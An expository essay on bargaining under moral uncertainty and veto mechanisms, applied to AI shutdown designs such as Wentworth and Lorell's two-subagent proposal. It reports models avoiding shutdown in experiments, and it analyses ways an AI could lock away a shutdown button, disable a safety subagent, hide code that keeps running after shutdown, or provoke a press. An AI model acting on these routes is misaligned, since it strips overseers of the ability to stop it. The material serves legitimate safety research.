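Suppose the disagreement point is worth 0 to both theories. The compromise gives each a gain of 9, for a score of 9. If X wins both issues, its gain is 10 but Y's is 0, so the score is 0.

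The rule excludes any option that is worse than the disagreement point for even one theory. This gives each theory something like a veto, however few seats it has. Its representative can insist on the disagreement point over anything worse, but can't use the veto to demand anything better. The seats affect only how the rule divides the gains above that point among the theories.

This protection can be very strong. If only the four outcomes in the earlier table are available, the compromise wins even if Y has 1% of the seats, because X winning both issues scores 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between outcomes, which reduces Y's power. With 1% of the seats, Y then gets a 10% chance of winning issue A, and X wins everything else.

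### Choosing the disagreement point

Nothing in the theories themselves determines what would happen if the imaginary talks failed, so the person applying the rule has to decide. The choice can matter more than the seats. Here is what happens to Y with 1% of the seats when lotteries are allowed:

| If the representatives don't agree | Value to X | Value to Y | Y's chance of winning issue A |
|---|---|---|---|
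| Each theory gets its worst result | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| A random draw, weighted by seats, picks one theory to decide both issues | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Nothing changes, and X already has its way on both issues | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the last case, Y would get nothing even with 99% of the seats, because any change would leave X worse off than the disagreement point.

A badly chosen disagreement point can also let an unlikely theory decide the outcome, although the Nash rule is less prone to such fanaticism than adding values is. Suppose X has 99% of the seats and Y has 1%. X values its preferred option at 1, Y's preferred option at 0 and disagreement at −1,000. Y values its own option at 1, X's at 0 and disagreement at −1. Relative to disagreement, X gains 1,001 from its own option and 1,000 from Y's, while Y gains 2 from its own option and 1 from X's. The weighted Nash scores are about 934 for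 X's option and 940 for Y's, so Y's option wins.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a disagreement point in which each theory's representative spends a share of the person's resources equal to the person's confidence in that theory. Someone torn between two unrelated charities would then split the donation in proportion to their confidence in the theory behind each.

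In another of their examples, Jane has equal confidence in a theory on which it is good to create more happy people and one on which it is wrong to create people at all. If she spends half her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, and each half has a value of 10, the total is 10 − 10 = 0. Malaria nets are worthwhile under both theories, though less so than each theory's preferred cause. The representatives therefore agree to spend everything on nets.

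This disagreement point is natural for dividing money, but many choices can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. Dangling only his legs over the track would still violate his rights, so splitting the choice can't partly satisfy a theory that forbids pushing him.

Another problem with the Nash rule is that its results, like the parliament's, can depend on which decisions the person considers together. If the person treats issues A and B separately and starts from each theory's worst result, the rule recommends a 51:49 lottery on each and misses the compromise. The rule can also treat splitting a donation between two charities as no better than flipping a weighted coin to decide which charity gets everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would find the coin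 just as good.

The 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness, with suitable normalisation, was better than bargaining. The published version leaves the question open.

### Should any theory have an absolute veto?

The strongest argument for an absolute veto is that compensation can't make up for some wrongs. If a theory implies that an act is murder, winning a vote on something else would not make the act acceptable to the theory's supporters. A veto represents the prohibition as the theory states it, whereas a weighted sum requires assigning it a finite value. The argument is most persuasive when the act is irreversible and little is lost by refusing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that even someone almost certain that only consequences matter might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a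 somewhat greater good.

Political philosophers defend a similar principle for governments. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2021) examines the view that state action is permissible only if it can be justified to all reasonable people. This in effect gives every reasonable moral view a veto over what the state does.

The strongest argument against giving every theory a veto is that the vetoes may leave no options. In Kira's case, each dinner is impermissible under at least two of the four theories. If every theory could veto what it forbids, she would eat nothing, which is presumably worse than the curry under all three theories based on welfare. Doing nothing can also be seriously wrong. If one theory forbids an act and another forbids failing to do it, the default outcome occurs regardless of how confident the person is in either theory.

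An absolute veto also ignores how much confidence the AI has in a theory. The theory that forbids almost all lies would have the same veto at a confidence of one in a million as at 90%, which is the fanaticism that normalisation and bargaining are meant to prevent. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that moral uncertainty can't support an exceptionless requirement to justify state action to everyone, though it does give institutions a reason to adopt the requirement as a commitment that stronger considerations can override.

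A narrower veto would cover only grave wrongs and be available only to theories in which the person has substantial confidence. If Kira's theories could veto only the dinners they strongly oppose, they would rule out the pork pie and the linguine but not the curry. But she would still need to decide what counts as strong opposition. If she used each theory's own standard, a theory that treats every wrong as grave would have far more vetoes than one that distinguishes serious wrongs from minor ones.

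## Two subagents that must agree: the shutdown proposal

When every member of a group has a veto, the group changes course only if nobody objects. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of AI agents, argued in 2019 that many sensible systems behave this way, keeping what they have unless a change suits every part of them. He and David Lorell later used the idea in a design for an AI that people can switch off. The AI has two *subagents*, which must agree on everything it does.

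### A committee that keeps what it has

Economists and AI researchers often model a decision-maker as a *utility maximiser*, which gives every option a number and always prefers the option with the higher number. The usual justification is that other ways of choosing waste resources. For example, someone might pay a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pepperoni, another to swap pepperoni for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for mushroom. They would end up with the same pizza and three pennies less.

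Wentworth pointed out that a system can avoid such cycles without being a utility maximiser. Suppose two people share a pizza and must both agree to any change. One cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. If they start with a plain pizza, they will accept whichever topping the waiter offers first and then add the other, but they will never swap one for the other.

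The pair's preferences are *incomplete*, which is different from being tied. A small improvement would break a tie, but if the waiter adds free olives to the mushroom pizza, the person who wants pepperoni still refuses the swap. No single set of numbers can describe these preferences, because the pepperoni pizza would need the same number as the mushroom pizza both with and without olives, even though the pair prefer the mushroom pizza with olives.

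A committee like this can reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. One way to build it is to have one member for each ranking of the options that respects the existing preferences. If the system prefers B to A, every member ranks B higher and the committee accepts a switch from A to B. If the system has no preference between them, some members rank A higher and others rank B higher, so some member vetoes a switch in either direction. Far fewer members are often enough. The pizza example needs only two, one that ranks pepperoni above mushroom and one that ranks mushroom above pepperoni.

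This result shows that the system behaves like a committee, but it doesn't establish that the system contains separate subagents. It also covers only definite outcomes, so it gives no rule for how such a system should choose between gambles.

Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Each trader refuses deals that would leave them worse off, so nobody can draw the market into a series of deals that returns it to where it started with less money. But the market's next choice depends on which traders have grown rich from earlier deals, so no single utility function describes it.

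### Trading away vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw part of this argument. They now think that members of such a committee can usually do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. The committee then behaves like a single utility maximiser.

Their example has the two of them sharing a pizza. They start with cheese and get three offers to swap whatever they have for a random pizza. To calculate the effect of an agreement, suppose that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas:

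| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Chance of ending with it, no agreement | Chance of ending with it, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can get stuck with mushroom because John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If John gives up his veto in exchange for David giving up his, the pair can move from mushroom to anchovy, which David likes, and then to pepperoni, which John likes.

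The exchange has to be balanced. If offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy, David would give up a lot of anchovy pizza and get little in return. The agreement can balance the exchange with a random draw before the first offer. In the table, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of 7/9. Anchovy is then as likely as before, and some of the chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni. The average utility rises from 3.02 to 3.07 for both.

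The same method works whenever the committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The members can keep making such agreements until no cases like this remain. Wentworth and Lorell show that a single utility function, possibly with ties, can then represent the committee's preferences.

A veto may therefore not last if members can make binding agreements. The delivery robot's safety module might stop vetoing one risky shortcut if the planner gave up two others, because the module estimates that the total risk would fall. But the designer may have wanted a hard veto to rule out trades between risks, and the agreement turns it back into a compensatory rule.

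Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as informal and list several gaps. It assumes that the members have the same beliefs about future offers, and that they look ahead when they make the agreement but consider only the next pizza when they vote. Wentworth and Lorell think better versions of the argument could fix both problems. An agreement may also fail if the members can't settle how to share the gains.

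### Can preferences stay incomplete?

The argument matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed training an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. Such an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off. But if systems with incomplete preferences tend to complete them, the AI could come to prefer running longer.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) rejects the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. The pizza argument assumes that members look only one step ahead and veto anything they don't prefer to what they have. An agent that looks further ahead and follows a different rule can avoid such strategies without completing its preferences.

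Thornley (2025) gives a similar reply in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* and uses ice cream flavours to help explain it. Someone prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. Suppose they have mint with chocolate chips and can swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint. If they choose at random each time, they end up with plain mint a quarter of the time, although they could have kept the mint with chocolate chips.

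They can prevent this by sticking to a plan, such as never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chocolate chips. They would still choose at random between pistachio and plain mint if they had never had the chocolate chips, so their preferences remain incomplete. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a choice. Thornley replies that this doesn't matter to an engineer, who needs to know only whether an AI can follow such a plan.

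For John and David, though, a plan to go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni works only if David promises not to veto the last step. That promise is very close to the agreement Wentworth and Lorell describe. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether such plans would settle only particular sequences of choices or eventually every choice the agent faces.

The two sides also mean different things by "no preference". When it has no preference, Wentworth's committee keeps what it has, whereas Thornley's agent chooses at random. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo to keep. His agent has preferences only between possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time, so no improvement to one future makes the agent prefer it to a shorter or longer one. Given some further conditions, he proves that the agent ignores any effect its actions have on when it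 will shut down, and so won't spend resources on delaying shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that training an agent to be neutral about how long it runs makes it less useful. He discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained software in this way to collect coins in simple grid games. In one example, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, which gives the software time to collect more coins. Ordinary software learns to press the button, but the neutral software presses it only half the time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral software would average 50.5 coins.

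### The shutdown proposal

In their own proposal, Wentworth and Lorell keep the committee and give its two members different assumptions about the future. The proposal addresses the shutdown problem that Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015, which is how to build an AI that pursues a goal competently but doesn't interfere when people want to turn it off.

Some AI models already ignore shutdown notices. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models partway through a series of maths problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that the evidence doesn't show that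 an AI would resist a clear and urgent request to prevent a catastrophe. A design that guaranteed compliance would still be valuable in case that conclusion is wrong.

In the proposal, the AI acts twice, and people can press a shutdown button between the two actions. The *task subagent* has a utility function that rewards doing the AI's job, and the *shutdown subagent* has one that rewards shutting down. Both must approve each action, or the AI takes a default action.

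The task subagent evaluates every plan as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent as if it will certainly be pressed. Both act as if nothing can affect whether it is pressed. In causal inference, the shutdown subagent's assumption is written do(button = pressed), which means setting the button's state directly in the model and leaving out its usual causes, such as a worried employee walking over to the button.

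Suppose the AI runs a warehouse where several forklifts are holding raised loads. The following scores are invented:

| First action | Task subagent's score, with the button unpressed | Shutdown subagent's score, with the button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | 5 |
| Start a program that obeys the button | 9 | 6 |
| Start a program that ignores the button | 10 | 0 |
| Start the obedient program and lock the button away from staff | 8 | 6 |

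The shutdown subagent gives the obedient program a 6 because the program lowers the loads before it stops, which is safer than leaving them in the air. The task subagent prefers the program that ignores the button, but the shutdown subagent vetoes it. The task subagent has no reason to lock the button away, because doing so takes time and it already treats the button as certain to stay unpressed. The two can therefore agree on the obedient program and leave the button alone.

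### The three claims

The first of Wentworth and Lorell's three claims about this design is that each subagent will bet all its influence on whether the button is pressed. The task subagent agrees to give up control if the button is pressed, and the shutdown subagent agrees to give up control if it isn't. Neither sees a downside to the bet, because each acts as if the case in which it loses can't happen. After the first action, the button's actual state determines which subagent controls the AI.

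The second claim is that the first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents, since either could otherwise veto it. This keeps shutdown possible. For example, the task subagent can't have the AI build a second AI to continue the job after a shutdown unless the shutdown subagent accepts it.

The third claim is that the AI won't try to influence whether people press the button, because both subagents act as if nothing can influence whether the button is pressed. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident about this claim, because they worry that the AI might make bets with outsiders who reason about the button normally, and that these bets could give it a reason to interfere.

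Even if all three claims are true, the protection has a gap. In the warehouse, the shutdown subagent would veto cutting the wire from the button to the machines, because the machines would then keep running after a press. But it scores locking the button away the same as leaving it alone, so only the cost of the lock stops the AI from using one. If locking the button away saved the AI time, the task subagent would favour it and the shutdown subagent would have no reason to object. The design also gives neither subagent a reason to protect the people who might press the button.

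### When doing nothing is good enough

The proposal works only if the shutdown subagent scores some useful action higher than the default. In the warehouse, it scores doing nothing at 5 and the obedient program at 6. If there were no raised loads and doing nothing scored 7, the shutdown subagent would veto every program and the AI would never start work. This deadlock would occur even though the veto was working as the designer specified.

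An obvious default for a dangerous AI is to do nothing when its subagents fail to agree, but a shutdown subagent is likely to want that outcome anyway. The designer could choose a worse default, but the AI would then take that action whenever the subagents failed to agree. For instance, if the default were to leave the machines running, a failure to agree could cause an accident.

Another possible remedy is to keep doing nothing as the default and add a second do-nothing action that gives the shutdown subagent a bonus. The subagents could agree to take this action whenever the button is pressed. With a bonus of 2, the obedient program would be worth 8 to the shutdown subagent and the default 7, so that subagent would approve the program. The program that ignores the button would still score 0, because the AI could no longer stop and collect the bonus.

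A large bonus could lead the shutdown subagent to accept harm that it should have blocked. For example, a program that only partly obeys the button, and scores 3 without the bonus, would also pass if the bonus were more than 4.

### Threats to block

Equal vetoes don't determine how the subagents share the benefits of agreeing. Wentworth and Lorell want the task subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the AI mainly does its job while remaining easy to shut down. But the shutdown subagent could refuse to approve anything until it gets a larger share.

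Suppose the AI can divide its effort between filling orders and making itself quicker to shut down. The task subagent wants 90% of the effort for orders, and the shutdown subagent wants an equal split. Each has to decide whether to insist on its demand or settle for the other's offer. If both insist, the AI takes the default, which is worth 0 to both. The table shows the percentage each subagent gets, with the task subagent's first:

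| | Shutdown subagent settles for 10% | Shutdown subagent insists on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Task subagent insists on 90%** | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Task subagent settles for 50%** | 50, 10 | 50, 50 |

If the shutdown subagent settles, it gets 10 for certain. If it insists, it gets 50 when the task subagent settles and nothing otherwise. So it should insist if it thinks the task subagent is more than 20% likely to settle. The task subagent should insist if it thinks the shutdown subagent is more than 56% likely to settle. If both are optimistic enough to insist, they deadlock, and each gets less than it would have under either division.

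A subagent can also gain by committing itself first. If the shutdown subagent makes itself unable to accept less than 50%, and the task subagent knows this, the task subagent does best to settle. The task subagent can use the same tactic, so both have a reason to commit quickly, before finding out what the other has done.

The strength of these threats depends on how bad the default is for each subagent. If doing nothing gave the shutdown subagent the equivalent of 9%, it would risk almost nothing by insisting, and it should insist if it saw more than about a 2% chance that the task subagent would settle.

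Giving the task subagent a larger weight doesn't solve this as long as both can still block every action. A designer could instead remove the negotiation and have ordinary software calculate both scores, discard any action that either subagent scores below the default, and choose the remaining action with the highest task score. In the warehouse, this selects the obedient program. Neither subagent could make threats, but the shutdown subagent also couldn't bargain for more than the minimum. An action it scored at 5.01 would beat one it scored at 9 if the first filled slightly more orders.

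### Acting outside the negotiation

The proposal assumes that the subagents affect the world only through actions they agree on. But it also assumes that both are very capable reasoners with conflicting goals. The task subagent could get more done if it removed the veto by disabling the shutdown subagent before anyone pressed the button. It might also exploit a security flaw to act without the shutdown subagent's approval.

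Even without an attack, a large difference in ability between the subagents could make the veto ineffective. The shutdown subagent can block only the dangers it recognises. If the task subagent understood code much better, it could propose a program with a hidden section that kept running after a shutdown, and the shutdown subagent might approve it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem of subagents breaking out and don't claim to solve it.

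The subagents must also agree with each other and with the staff about what counts as pressing the button. Suppose the staff replace a physical button with a command on a screen. If the shutdown subagent still refers to the old button, it never wins its bet, and the task subagent keeps control after the staff give the command.

### One subagent for every instruction

Two subagents are enough only when there is a single opportunity to press the button. Suppose people could press it on any of 100 days. On the first day, the task subagent could offer to give up control permanently if people press the button that day, in exchange for permanent control if they don't. The shutdown subagent acts as if the button will be pressed that day, so it accepts. If nobody presses it that day, the AI can ignore the button on the other 99 days.

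Wentworth and Lorell's solution uses one subagent for each time at which someone could first press the button, and another that acts as if nobody ever will. This makes 101 subagents in the example. The one for day 50 would veto the first-day deal because it acts as if someone will first press the button on day 50.

The same approach could in principle make an AI follow other instructions, with one subagent for each sequence of instructions people might give. But each additional yes-or-no instruction doubles the number of subagents with a veto, so ten instructions would require 1,024. If each subagent independently vetoed 1% of proposals, 101 subagents would let through 36% of them, and 1,024 would let through about one in 30,000.

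The subagents' vetoes wouldn't be fully independent. The subagents for days 50 and 51 want almost the same thing and would veto almost the same proposals, so adding the second blocks few additional proposals. This makes the design more plausible for a shutdown button than for general instructions. A subagent that expects an order to build a power station and one that expects an order to bake a cake may disagree sharply about how the AI should spend its first hour.

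### Multiplying the two utilities

Wentworth and Lorell leave open how the subagents should bargain. A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, tried the Nash bargaining rule from the previous section, giving both subagents equal power. In this version, the AI multiplies the two utilities and chooses the action with the highest expected product.

The task utility depends only on what the AI does. The shutdown utility depends on the button and can take three values:

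- 1 if the button is pressed and the AI shuts down
- 0 if the button is pressed and the AI keeps running
- *m* if the button isn't pressed.

Because of the zero, the AI has no reason to disobey the button once someone has pressed it. If it kept running, the product would be zero, however much work it did. Shutting down gives a positive product as long as the task utility is still above zero after a shutdown.

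Before that, however, it may have a reason to influence whether anyone does. Suppose the task utility is 0.8 if the AI finishes its work and 0.4 if it shuts down partway through. The AI's incentive then depends on *m*:

| Value of *m* | Product if the button is pressed | Product if it isn't | What the AI gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Getting someone to press the button |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
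| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Preventing anyone from pressing it |

Setting *m* to 0.5 works only because a shutdown happens to halve the task utility. On another job, a shutdown might lower the task utility from 0.8 to 0.72. The product would then be 0.72 with the button pressed and 0.4 without, so the AI would gain from a shutdown. For instance, it might behave badly on purpose to alarm the staff into pressing the button.

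The AI will even do its job less well in order to influence the button. Let B be the product if the button is pressed and N the product if it isn't. If an action lowers both by k but reduces the probability of a press by d, it is worthwhile for the AI when

d × (N − B) > k.

If *m* is 1 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, the AI's expected score is 0.6. Locking the button away lowers both products by 0.1 but reduces the chance of a press to zero, which raises the expected score to 0.7, so the AI locks it away. When B is larger than N, the same reasoning favours accepting some loss to get the button pressed.

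A.H. notes that this is the same trilemma Soares and colleagues found. At any point, the AI prefers that the shutdown button be pressed, prefers that it not be pressed, or is exactly indifferent, and indifference is usually a coincidence. A designer can force the AI to value both outcomes equally, but this has its own problems. A.H. expects unequal bargaining power to produce similar results, and suggests that a different bargaining rule might do better.

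### What the counterfactual adds

A.H. didn't intend the result as a refutation, because it leaves out the assumption that the button's state is fixed. Wentworth commented on A.H.'s post that this assumption was the main missing piece, because it removes the incentive to manipulate the button. Under this assumption, the task subagent in the last example would act as if the button will stay unpressed whether or not it is locked away. It would compare 0.8 for leaving the button alone with 0.7 for locking it away, and so prefer to leave it alone.

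Each subagent must consider more than the cases in which the button ends up in its assumed state. Suppose three cases are equally likely: someone presses the button, nobody presses it, or the AI wins control of it and can choose whether to press it. The first two are worth 0 to both subagents. The third is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent, whether or not the AI presses the button.

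| If the AI wins control | Task subagent's average over cases with the button unpressed | Shutdown subagent's average over cases with the button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| It presses the button | 0 | −3 |
| It leaves the button unpressed | 3 | 0 |

Both subagents prefer the second plan. By leaving the button unpressed, the AI moves the third case from the shutdown subagent's average to the task subagent's, which raises both averages. The subagents would therefore agree to control the button, although neither gains anything real from it. If each instead calculates its average by setting the button's state by hand in all three cases, the averages are 2 and −2 under both plans, and the subagents have no reason to interfere.

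The counterfactual assumption has the drawback of making the AI act on false beliefs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an employee will press the button, and an outsider offers the AI a bet. The AI loses $1 if the button's state matches what the employee does, and wins $5 if it doesn't. A working button always matches, so the AI is certain to lose the bet.

Both subagents would still approve the bet if they valued money. The task subagent acts as if the button will stay unpressed even if the employee presses it, so it calculates a 30% chance of a mismatch and an expected gain of $0.80. The shutdown subagent acts as if the button will be pressed even if the employee never touches it, so it calculates a 70% chance of a mismatch and an expected gain of $3.20. Requiring unanimous approval doesn't help because both subagents make the same mistake about what causes the button to change.

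One possible repair is to add a third subagent that has ordinary beliefs about the button and cares only about making money from bets with the other two. Its bets would correct the AI's odds, much as a well-informed trader corrects a market price. But it would also bring back the knowledge that the AI's actions can affect the button, and it is unclear whether this would restore the incentive to interfere.

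## A proposer facing a member with a veto

In the shutdown proposal, the two subagents bargain as equals. Many systems instead have a *proposer*, which chooses the proposal the others vote on, and a safety member that can only accept or reject it. Political scientists and economists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s, mainly in legislatures, school boards and courts. In their models, the proposer can often get much of what it wants despite the veto. Each of the safety member's weaknesses has at least a partial remedy.

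### A worse default makes a weaker veto

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a proposer who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the offer fails, the default outcome applies. The proposer knows how the voters rank the outcomes. Each voter has one ideal point on a line, and outcomes get steadily worse for that voter in either direction from it.

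Suppose two modules set the temperature of a cold store. The safety module's ideal is 3°C, because frost damages the food below that and bacteria grow faster above it. The energy module makes the proposals, and its ideal is 10°C. For the safety module, one degree too warm is as bad as one degree too cold. It accepts a proposal that is exactly as good as the default.

| Default (°C) | What the safety module accepts | Result (°C) |
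|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 to 10 | 10 |
| −2 | −2 to 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| 3 | Only 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 |

If the default is 0, the store will be three degrees too cold unless the modules agree. So the safety module accepts anything up to three degrees too warm, and the energy module proposes 6 degrees. In general, if the default *d* is below the safety module's ideal *s*, the highest temperature it accepts is 2*s* − *d*.

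In the first three rows, the result is as far from the safety module's ideal as the default is. The veto protects the safety module from anything worse than the default, but the energy module gets all the benefit of agreeing. If the safety module made the proposals instead, it could propose 3 when the default was 0, and the energy module would accept because 3 is closer to 10 than 0 is.

Romer and Rosenthal developed the model to explain public spending. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to spend as much as possible on replacing a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition, even though its condition doesn't affect the best size for the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one.

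Romer and Rosenthal also apply the model to school budgets in Oregon. When voters there rejected a budget, a district could spend only an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. For many districts this amount was zero. They predict that, other things being equal, districts with a fallback of zero would end up with larger budgets than districts with a generous fallback. They had not tested this when they published the paper.

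One remedy is to set the default close to the safety member's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal make a similar recommendation about proposals to review government programmes from a budget of zero every few years. They warn that such reviews could strengthen the agencies, because legislators would approve inflated budgets to keep essential programmes running, and they argue that a default above zero would control spending better. But a default at the safety member's ideal removes its reason to accept any change, as with the shutdown subagent that was content to do nothing.

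The proposer also shouldn't be able to influence the default. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes it. In practice, a default can get worse while the members wait. A delivery robot with a full battery can safely stand still for hours, but one with a nearly empty battery may soon be stranded. A safety module that votes early therefore has a stronger veto than one that votes at the last minute.

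### Offering the veto-holder a menu

The energy module could propose exactly 6°C only because it had access to the safety module's ideal. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) considers a proposer that is unsure of the veto-holder's ideal and can offer several options at once. The veto-holder picks one or rejects them all.

Suppose the default is 0°C and the safety module's ideal depends on what is in the store. The energy module assigns a 20% chance to an ideal of 4°C and an 80% chance to 7°C. Its goal is the highest possible average temperature.

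| Offer (°C) | Result if the ideal is 4 | Result if the ideal is 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0 (vetoed) | 10 | 8.0 |
| 4 or 10 | 4 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Anything from 0 to 10 | 4 | 7 | 6.4 |

The menu of 4 or 10 is best for the energy module. If the safety module's ideal is 7, both options are three degrees off, and the table shows the result when the safety module picks 10. The menu is also better for the safety module than an offer of only 10 when its ideal is 4, and no worse when its ideal is 7.

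Kartik and colleagues prove that a proposer does best by offering every option between the default and its own ideal if veto-holder ideals closer to the default are always more likely than those further away, because a demanding offer would then run a high risk of a veto. With this offer, the veto-holder often gets exactly what it wants, and the proposer loses most of its advantage. If ideals closer to the proposer's are more likely, and the proposer cares only about the average result, it should offer just its own ideal.

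Under the conditions studied, a proposer that dislikes risk offers a wider menu of options, while one that expects the veto-holder to agree with it offers a narrower menu. A safety member with a reputation for being easy to satisfy may therefore get fewer choices.

A designer could require a planner to submit several routes, including slower ones, and let the safety module choose, even when the planner wouldn't benefit from offering a choice. However, a planner that selects the routes itself could submit its preferred route with only worse alternatives, so the designer should specify the range of options or have another module generate some of them.

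Uncertainty may protect the veto-holder less if the proposer can try again after a rejection. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) find several possible patterns, including one where the proposer starts with a demanding offer and quickly compromises, and another where it starts with a cautious offer that only a cautious veto-holder would accept. In the cold store, the energy module would first propose about 4°C. A rejection would show that the veto-holder's ideal was 7°C, and the energy module could then insist on 10°C. It would get almost the same average as with the best menu, without committing to its later offers in advance.

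The second pattern works only if the safety module, whose ideal is 7, rejects an offer of 4 because it expects an offer of 10 next. The designer could let the safety module make a counterproposal when it rejects an offer, so that a rejection does more than inform the proposer's next offer.

### Bundling good and bad items

A proposer can also combine an item the safety module would accept with one it would reject. Suppose a planner proposes that the delivery robot stop to recharge and then take a shortcut through a crowded market. The safety module scores the charging stop at +5, the shortcut at −3 and rejecting both at 0. If it has to vote on the whole package, it accepts because the total is +2. If it can vote on each item separately, it accepts the charging stop and blocks the shortcut, for a total of +5.

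A member that votes on a package as a whole is using a compensatory rule, since good items can offset bad ones. A hard veto on collision risk would stop the shortcut only if the module applied it to the shortcut itself rather than to the package's total score.

Fox and Polborn (2022), in *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation*, analyse this problem for a legislature and an executive controlled by rival parties. The following invented example uses their model, with a planner as the legislature and a safety module as the executive:

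| Item | Value to planner | Value to safety module |
|---|---|---|
| Repair that both need | +10 | +10 |
| Planner's main request | +8 | −2 |
| Planner's extra request | +3 | −7 |
| Safety module's main request | −2 | +8 |

The result depends on the kind of veto:

| Veto | What passes | Planner's total | Safety module's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole package | Repair and both of the planner's requests | 21 | 1 |
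| On each item | Repair only | 10 | 10 |
| On each item, in alternating turns | Repair and both main requests | 16 | 16 |

When its veto covers the whole package, the safety module accepts two harmful items to get the repair. A more valuable repair can leave the safety module worse off. If the repair were worth only 8 to each, the safety module would reject the planner's first package, and the planner would have to add the safety module's main request. The safety module would then get 7 instead of 1.

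A veto on each item, known in politics as a line-item veto, prevents this but also stops useful trades. The planner and the safety module would each gain if both main requests passed. But the safety module would strike out the planner's request and keep its own, so the planner doesn't offer the trade.

Fox and Polborn therefore propose an alternating line-item veto. The safety module can strike out items, the planner can strike out more from what remains, and they continue until one makes no further cuts. If the safety module removed the planner's main request, the planner would remove the safety module's, leaving only the repair. Both do better by keeping the trade. To reach that outcome, each member must anticipate the other's response, which simple software may not do.

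The evidence from real governments is less clear. Fox and Polborn report that many studies find line-item vetoes have little effect on how much US states spend. But total spending doesn't show which items a veto removed or what a legislature left out because it expected a veto.

Losing some useful trades may be acceptable if a safety veto prevents harmful bundles. A designer could have the safety module check each item separately and then check the whole package, because two items that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, a robot may be safe at high speed on a wide path or at low speed on a narrow one, but it shouldn't take the narrow path at high speed. The final check should also cover any changes made after approval. Some items, such as steering and braking in the same manoeuvre, can't be separated, so the module has to check them together.

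### Controlling the evidence

A safety member may rely on the proposer for its information as well as its options. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much influence this can give the proposer, even if it never lies. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses how to investigate, but must report the result honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

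Now suppose 60% of proposals are safe, and a safety module approves a proposal only if it is at least 90% confident that it is safe. The proposer wants as many approvals as possible and chooses a test that every safe proposal passes. To find the share *x* of harmful proposals that can also pass, set the module's confidence after a pass to exactly 90%:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*x*) = 0.9.

This gives *x* = 1/6. Two thirds of all proposals pass, and the module approves them. Here are the results for 600 proposals, of which 360 are safe and 240 are harmful:

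| Evidence available to the safety module | Safe proposals approved | Harmful proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| All the facts | 360 | 0 |
| The proposer's test | 360 | 40 |

The test is worthless to the safety module overall. Requiring 90% confidence makes sense if a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false block, and at that ratio the 40 missed harms are exactly as bad as the 360 false blocks that rejecting everything would cause.

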